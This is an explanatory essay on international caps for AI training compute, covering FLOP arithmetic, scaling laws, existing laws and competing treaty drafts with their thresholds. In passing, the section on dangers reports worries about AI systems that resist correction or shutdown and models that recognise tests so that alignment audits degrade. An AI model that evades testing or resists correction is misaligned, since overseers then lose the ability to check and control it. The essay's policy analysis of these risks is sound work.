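# International limits on AI training compute: setting, verifying and enforcing them, and what energy has to do with it

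## What training compute is and why governments might limit it

An international limit on AI training compute is an agreement among states that nobody will use more than a set amount of computation to train an AI system, or that nobody will do so without notifying an authority or getting its consent. So far, such agreements have only been proposed, but training compute has already been used in domestic rules. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose systemic risks and puts extra duties on their developers. Some international proposals are much stricter. *An International Agreement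 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 operations.

In AI, "compute" means both the processing work that computer chips do and the chips themselves. The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model.

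### Training a model on thousands of chips

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. Developers first collect text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lecture from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) treats this preparation as a serious engineering problem. Software has to turn more than two trillion tokens into files, draw on different text collections in fixed proportions, and keep the process reproducible when machines fail.

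The chips then repeat one step many times. The model takes in a batch of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token. Software compares these probabilities with the actual next token, works out how a small change in each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has 405 billion parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), puts its pre-training at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with some 16 million tokens in each batch. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one step takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and the run takes about a million steps.

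One top-end AI chip of 2023 would need some 3,000 years for that. So developers divide the work. Each group of chips takes a share of the batch, and usually a share of the parameters too, because a large model does not fit into one chip's memory. After every step the chips exchange results so that all copies of the model stay identical, which is why they sit close together and need very fast connections. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) put the clusters behind frontier models at thousands to tens of thousands of chips. Sites have grown since: by the end of 2025 a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for the AI developer Anthropic, held about 700,000, on an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware.)

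Predicting text in this way is called pre-training. It is followed by post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes post-training as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Post-training used to take little compute. By Erben and colleagues' rough estimate, fine-tuning Llama 3 on worked examples took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Many published figures for "training compute" still cover only the final pre-training run, so two correct figures for the same model can differ.

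Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and a single inference takes very little compute compared with training. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and one inference takes about 3 × 10^11, so a trillion inferences use as much compute as one training run. Popular services reach that number. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which set out the general case for regulating compute, estimated that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute. The same data centres can do both training and inference, which makes inspectors' work harder.

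### From FLOP to chips, days and electricity

FLOP measures the total number of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. A limit on training compute applies to the total, so even a slow cluster can exceed it if it runs for long enough.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit by rated peak speed. A chip rated for 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, even if it runs slower in practice.

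**An H100-equivalent does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second in training and draws about 1 kilowatt together with its server.** These figures link all the quantities above. The speed is 40% of the H100's specified peak of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which developers have traditionally used for training. The peak is about twice as high, 1.98 × 10^15, with less precise 8-bit numbers. 40% is a reasonable estimate because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

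The figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent is an average over a mix of old and new chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so it does about 1.8 times as much work per watt. Epoch AI's assumed mix for the end of 2025 gives 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which is close to the 10,000 for 10 megawatts that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses for detecting data centres.

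With this conversion, some round amounts of training compute look as follows.

| Training compute | Years on one H100-equivalent | Days on 10,000 | Days on 100,000 | Electricity for chips and servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 GWh |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 29 | 2.9 | 7 GWh |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 290 | 29 | 69 GWh |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 2,900 | 290 | 690 GWh |

The speed and power figures in this conversion could each be off by a factor of about two. Epoch AI believes that the major labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers, and a developer that does so at the same utilisation gets nearly 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second from each H100-equivalent. Cooling and other site equipment also need power beyond the kilowatt already counted. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including this equipment. Its *Introducing the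 AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which gives a little under 2 kilowatts each.

These stocks are very large compared with the thresholds now in law. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one run, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in under two days. In practice, most of such a fleet is busy serving customers and running experiments, but OpenAI clearly has enough chips to exceed a limit at that level.

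### Why more compute has meant more capable models

The link between compute and ability rests on empirical patterns called scaling laws. As developers increase a model's parameters and training data together, and therefore the compute used to train it, its loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen) falls along a smooth curve. The curve is regular enough that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by extrapolating from much smaller models. Across the 231 language models in a chart that Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger training runs reach lower loss. Developers acted on this pattern, increasing the compute behind notable models four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

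People worry about whether a model can do things like write a working exploit or run a research project, which loss predicts only loosely. Early, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then jumped well above chance. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. Pistillo and colleagues grant the point but think it changes little, since in many tasks only the right answer counts. That seems correct for regulators, because a dangerous skill that is useless at 90% and works at 100% can become a threat suddenly even if the underlying improvement is steady.

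There is also evidence that ability can grow without much extra compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, researchers raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% with about 2% more training compute. DeepSeek's 20% produced a disproportionate gain in reasoning. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, also steadily lowers the compute that any given ability requires. Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but they still rate training compute the best proxy available before a model is deployed. They think heavy pre-training lays a foundation, and techniques that need less compute then draw abilities out of it. If so, a compute limit restricts pre-training but does much less to restrict the improvements developers make afterward.

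### The dangers behind the proposals

Advocates of limits have three dangers chiefly in mind.

One risk is loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Another is misuse. Executive Order 14110 named models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that enable powerful cyberattacks.

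The third has moved to the centre of the debate during 2026, and it makes the other two worse. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building their successors. This research could move too fast for the people who are supposed to oversee it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment (getting a model's aims to match what people intend), developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes a similar warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities soon that developers may not be testing for. He also expects the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade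 as models get better at recognising tests. On this view, a limit holds capability roughly where it is until the means of understanding and monitoring models have caught up.

A compute limit suits general-purpose frontier models, which take enormous amounts of compute to train and whose abilities nobody can fully list in advance. It does little about narrow scientific tools. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only a few weeks of training on 16 specialised chips. No workable cap would cover either program. A limit on training also does not restrict how many copies of an existing model a company runs, and automated research uses large amounts of inference compute.

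### What makes compute attractive to regulate

Governments might base rules on compute despite its loose connection to danger, largely because the alternatives are harder to control. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy and send anywhere at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that inspectors can detect large collections of them, governments can deny them to particular users, and anyone can count them.

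Compute is also known in advance, because a developer has to settle the size of the model and the amount of data, and reserve the chips, before a large run begins. Erben and colleagues suggest that a company can usually tell that it will cross a compute threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts. Tests of dangerous capabilities need a trained model, so they come later, when a dangerous model may already exist. However, a regulator that acts before training knows how big the model will be but very little about what it will do.

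Counting training compute is reasonably objective. An outsider can estimate the FLOP from the hardware (how many chips, how fast, for how long) or from the model (how many parameters, how many tokens). Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the gaps between legal thresholds, which tend to be a factor of ten. The industry still has no agreed standard for what to include in the count.

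Outsiders can, at least in principle, check how much computation was used without seeing the model or its code. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and Pistillo and colleagues note that the same records could show how much computation a customer has used. Very few companies supply the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, so authorities can trace them from the factory. However, Erben and colleagues think comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements.

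Limits on training compute are also attractive because the largest training runs are so expensive that a rule aimed at them doesn't affect universities and small firms. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP covers more developers, so it protects smaller ones less.

Pistillo and colleagues therefore conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using it to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models. Neither paper argues for a prohibition, which would require compute to be a much more reliable proxy for risk. A reporting rule that catches a harmless model only creates paperwork, but a cap would prevent that model from being trained, while still allowing a dangerous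 model just under the limit.

### The three parts of an agreement

If only one country regulates compute, data centres and the companies that rent them out could move to places with weaker rules, because customers can use chips remotely. This is the practical reason for seeking an agreement between states.

Koopmanschap and Barten find three components in any such agreement. Rules define what the parties commit to. An institution enforces the rules, settles disputes and penalises violations. Technical mechanisms, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centres, are meant to check whether the parties comply.

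The parts of a compute limit have to fit together, as the draft treaty shows. Its central rule limits training FLOP, which inspectors can't see, so it also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips would take about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires monitoring, in 18 days, so a cluster small enough to stay outside monitored facilities could still carry out training that the treaty requires to be monitored.

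## Deciding what the limit should do: report, license or prohibit

A compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, can be used in three ways. Under a reporting threshold, developers who exceed it must tell an authority and usually do some safety work. Under a licence, they may not start training until an authority agrees. Under a compute cap, nobody may train above the threshold. The European and American laws passed so far all set reporting thresholds. Most of the treaty proposals combine a cap with a lighter duty below it.

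### What current laws ask of developers

The European Union has the lowest of these thresholds. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed 10^25 FLOP or will pass it. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, though the developer may contest this. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers who neglect them began a year later. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but the threshold gives it no power to forbid a training run.

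California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold, requires similar plans from large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

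Executive Order 14110, now revoked, required developers to report large training runs that were under way, describe how they protected the model, and share the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

A company that meets these duties may lawfully train a model of any size. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) regards this as the main gap in the European Act. The essay opposes building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human capability. It objects that the Act exempts military AI and can keep such systems off the European market but does not stop companies from developing them.

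### The case for each design

Reporting is the least demanding of the three options for governments and developers. A government can require it without first deciding how dangerous large models are, and it learns who is training which models. Pistillo and colleagues add that training compute could matter in court even where no statute sets a threshold, because a judge might treat a very large run as evidence that the developer could have foreseen harm. But under a law that only requires reporting, an authority that receives an alarming report can do little about the training itself.

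A licence lets an authority distinguish between two models of the same size, because the developer has to show that each model is safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Cloud companies could enforce licences fairly simply by refusing to serve unlicensed firms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues to do this.

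A developer seeking a licence would have difficulty proving that its model is safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for reactors is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, but nobody can yet produce such a number for a language model. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which says that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Even the wording of a prompt can change a model's score significantly. Scholefield and colleagues also report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may be harmless too, because being able to answer questions does not mean it can help a novice build a weapon. A licensing authority using today's tests would probably refuse some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones.

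A compute cap avoids the problem because nobody has to judge the model. Aguirre supports using a cap against superintelligence in particular because a prohibition needs as precise a definition as possible, and a number of FLOP provides one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that a rule that waits for evidence of dangerous abilities may come too late, since nobody can predict when they will appear. Once a model exists that can do great harm just by running, governments have to control its use as well as any further training, which would take much more intrusive inspection.

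Drafters try to exempt harmless large models from the cap, but deciding which models qualify requires the same judgement about safety that the cap was meant to avoid.

### The treaty proposals side by side

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an early template, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Scholefield and colleagues note that its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation adds a single international laboratory, which would in effect hold the only licence to build models that are too risky for companies but still below the ban.

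*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would also put frontier development under one international body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on mechanisms. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and on access to them that would let governments halt training above a chosen level.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Duty at lower levels | Other limits |
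|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | Regulation from 10^21 | None on speed |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Regulation, and above 10^23 only a joint laboratory may train | None on speed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | No further training of existing models above 10^23 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Not specified | 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters, as an example |
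| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 | Clusters: ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Registration from 10^25 | No AI system may run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s; clusters from 10^18 need regular permission |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed level | Audits above a level that safety institutes choose | Pause if auditors find unacceptable risk |

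The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. It also lists 10^25 as a strict limit for Al Ramiah and colleagues, which is firmer than the wording of their paper. The paper mentions 10^25 as one of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and says that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. The comparison classes Aguirre's 10^25 as a licensing threshold, but Aguirre's essay requires only registration and reporting at that level. The essay bases permission on what the system can do, so a developer would need prior approval of a safety plan for any system that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, regardless of its size.

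Two of the proposals also limit computing speed. *A Narrow Path* caps a cluster at 10^19 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a cluster would need more than three years to reach the banned 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors would have plenty of time to notice. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running a system after training. He fears that people will lose control of an AI that works much faster than they can follow, and compares them to a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster.

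### A pause that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty with no ceiling on training compute. National AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and revise it as needed. Public auditors would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. The auditors would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse or loss of control. If they concluded that it did, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms would separately audit the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military projects, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

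This is politically easier to accept than a ban, because no country has to give up a model until auditors find something wrong with it. It also partly solves the timing problem, since tests during training can reveal a dangerous ability before the run finishes.

The treaty depends on the tests being good enough. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for a pause, because they cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science, and also allow auditors to demand a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks stay below a stated level.

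The most revealing tests need confidential access to the model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The United States would then mostly audit American companies and China mostly Chinese ones, and each government would have to order its own leading developers to stop based on its own officials' findings. The treaty would need institutes to accept each other's results, which would take a lot of trust between rivals.

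### How the strictest draft would work

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed of these treaties, with articles, definitions and commentary. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and which other powers could join later. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work, and any Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

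Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data and estimate how much compute the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list. This is in effect a licence, and the requirement starts at a thousandth of the European reporting threshold.

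Countries would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents into declared and monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them and use them remotely. The technical body would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. The final articles set out responses to violations, ranging from sanctions to disrupting an offender's AI work.

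A limit on FLOP alone would let models improve through better methods, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a run over many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do such research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors would interview these researchers and track where they work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

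The technical body could also exempt particular training runs, even above 10^24 FLOP. The draft gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples.

The draft would let people keep using existing models. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download, so a ban on their use would have been hopeless. The draft does forbid improving them with more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. If about a fifth of that went into post-training, as the estimate mentioned earlier suggests, its post-training alone used roughly eight times the permitted amount.

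The case for letting people keep using old models is weaker than it was in August 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of that month, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Newer models do help to build their successors, and an agreement signed now would leave them in use. Inspectors would have to monitor what those models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a training run. In the version published in July 2026, they still call the plan technically sufficient if implemented today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

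Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI abilities, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they accept that a system for monitoring data centres and researchers could serve an authoritarian government. But they argue that the present course is worse in that respect too, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it.

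They justify these drawbacks by the size of the danger. They say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, far above the risk governments accept from nuclear power. The comparison is fair, but the agreement is worth its drawbacks only to the extent that it would lower the risk. As they acknowledge, a secret state project or a country that refused to join could defeat it. A reader who thinks the risk is far below 10%, or who doubts that inspectors could find a secret project, will reasonably reach a different conclusion.

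### Why the ceilings differ a thousandfold

The ceilings in these proposals range from 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) to 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre). Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train Llama 3, which is 38 times the lowest ceiling and about 4% of the highest.

Most of the gap comes from the plans' different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI before it can automate AI research, because they expect such systems to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. Nobody knows how much compute that takes, so they choose a level at which they think models are still safe, leaving some margin for better methods. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence, but says that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, so he adds other rules. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for any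 harm, whether or not they were at fault, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. Systems that lack one of those three properties, or that use less than a tenth of the capped compute, could qualify for ordinary liability.

The plans also differ in what people would have to give up. No model had used 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre wrote, so the cap would have prevented only future growth. Aguirre expects society to lose surprisingly little, because narrower AI tools could provide most of the benefits. Scher and colleagues would rule out new models even at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People would keep the models they had, but new general-purpose models would have to be smaller than many already in use. The 2023 treaty had the same ceiling, but it would have required people to give up less at the time. GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly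 a third of the amount allowed.

Neither number is based on a measurement of where danger begins, so the choice between them depends largely on which mistake seems worse. If 10^24 FLOP is too low, the world loses years of useful models, although the parties can raise the limit later. If 10^27 is too high, somebody may build the system that the treaty was supposed to prevent. OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could already have performed 10^27 FLOP in about 17 days if all of it had worked on a single run.

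A high cap therefore makes sense only if the liability rules and licences beneath it are in place in time. Aguirre thinks legislators could clarify liability quickly but worries that the rest will take too long. The European AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and he doubts that AI developers will give governments that much time.

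## Choosing the number and keeping it current

In principle, drafters can derive a compute cap in four steps. They name the ability they want to prevent, such as automating AI research, and estimate how much training compute would produce it. They divide that estimate by a safety margin, in case the ability appears sooner than expected. Then they allow for better training methods, which will let developers reach the same ability with less compute before the parties next revise the cap. As a formula:

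cap = D / (m × g^t)

Here D is the compute at which the dangerous ability appears, m is the safety margin, g is the factor by which methods improve each year, and t is the number of years until the next revision.

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 10^26 FLOP, the margin is 10 and the parties revise the cap after two years. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If they improve sixfold a year, it is 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train GPT-3. Nobody knows D, and any error in it changes the cap by the same factor. Researchers also disagree about g.

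### Why nobody knows where danger begins

The obvious way to estimate D is with a scaling law. The simplest form is L = a × C^(−b), where L is pretraining loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to small training runs.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why this method does not give D. Loss means little by itself, because no known value marks the point where a model can plan a biological attack or run a research programme.

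To fill the gap, Barnett and Besiroglu ask how hard it would be to tell a model's writing from a person's, and use that to connect loss with ability. Another approach uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting AI agents' benchmark scores, checking each against past results. Some predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human comparisons of models' answers, and then predicted the benchmark score from that.

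Even with a good forecast of a benchmark score, a regulator still has to relate that score to what the model can do in the world, which MIRI calls a notoriously difficult task. There is also much less evidence about how post-training or inference compute affects ability than there is for pre-training compute.

Another weakness of scaling laws matters more for a treaty, which is that the constants a and b hold only for the methods and data used in the small runs. When a company finds a better method, it gets a new curve, so a forecast made this year can be badly wrong by next year even if the original fit was perfect. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a treaty had already stopped progress on methods and data, but the first limit would have to be chosen before then.

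### MIRI's case for 10^24

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. It says nobody knows how high a threshold would be too high, or how much compute would produce superintelligence or an automated AI researcher.

Without a value for D, MIRI bases the cap on existing models, which it considers not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and sets it below them at 10^24 FLOP. For comparison, it cites two models near the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

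MIRI proposes a limit below the frontier because it thinks frontier models may be close to dangerous. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices build biological or chemical weapons. There was also anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up work inside the companies. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

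Uncertainty about how much training compute is dangerous is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't single out 10^24 FLOP as the limit. The same uncertainty would justify 10^23, which would rule out a larger number of useful models. The analogy to a cliff hidden in fog leaves out the value of those models, and it assumes that a dangerous level exists.

Practical considerations narrow the range a little. MIRI sets its lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users will not cross it by mistake. A higher cap would be easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips are more noticeable than 1,000, but MIRI gives this little weight. It estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 10^15 useful FLOP per second from each chip. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, the same run would take five years.

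The number depends on the cap's purpose. Someone mainly worried about job losses might want a cap low enough that no new model exceeds the best existing one. MIRI's purpose is narrower, and it expects the unacceptable level of ability to be above that of today's best models, though it cannot say how far above.

MIRI expected its agreement to take effect in one to two years, and by then a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than it does now. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B within the cap after about a year and a half. At sixfold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run after two years would match a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, roughly what Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.

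Once the agreement is in force, MIRI relies on the restrictions on training research to limit AI capabilities, which it describes as taking two gambles. The first is that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods known when the agreement starts. The second is that nobody can build it with 10^22 FLOP and methods discovered illegally afterwards.

### What better methods do to a fixed cap

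The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. MIRI cites the study but notes that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. Another paper by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. The table applies both rates to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Years from now | Compute needed if methods improve 3-fold a year | Compute needed if they improve 6-fold a year |
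|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

To hold ability constant, a cap has to fall ninefold in two years at the slower rate and 36-fold at the faster one. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 after about 4.2 years at the slower rate or 2.6 years at the faster one. After 8.4 or 5.1 years it would take only 10^22, and under the draft treaty a developer could train the model without anyone's permission.

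A fixed cap therefore slows progress without stopping it. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. If methods also improved threefold a year, developers gained about as much each year as they would have from 13 times more compute with unchanged methods. With training compute frozen, they would still gain threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, as in scaling laws, that is about 42% of the earlier pace, or 54% if methods improve sixfold a year. So a fixed cap removes roughly half of the growth, and less than half if methods have lately become the main source of gains.

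These rates are averages, and they may not apply to small training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many new methods help much more at large scale. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. If that pattern is common, a developer held to 10^24 FLOP would get less from methods invented at the frontier than the table implies, and the cap would last longer. The cap might also prevent researchers from discovering some methods, since they could not test them at the scale where they help.

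The rate itself can change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The index reflects extra compute as well as better methods, so it does not measure g directly. Still, a schedule of cuts drawn up in early 2024 would probably have been too slow. The next change could be larger, because AI systems now do some of the research that makes training more efficient.

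### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

In December 2026, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, that some had used much less, and that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted that the count includes post-training.

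A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models as it did. A cap of 10^27, which Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* both propose, is more than ten times the compute those models used. If training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year for two more years, a run at that cap would equal one of between 9 × 10^27 and 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP today, at least 90 times the compute of most of the 2026 Claude models. Both plans would have to rely almost entirely on the registration or licensing that starts at 10^25.

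The disclosure also suggests that MIRI's margin is smaller than it seemed. If a frontier model needs 10^26 FLOP or less, a cap of 10^24 FLOP is at most 100 times lower. Two years of better methods would shrink that gap to about 11 times at the slower rate of improvement and less than 3 times at the faster one.

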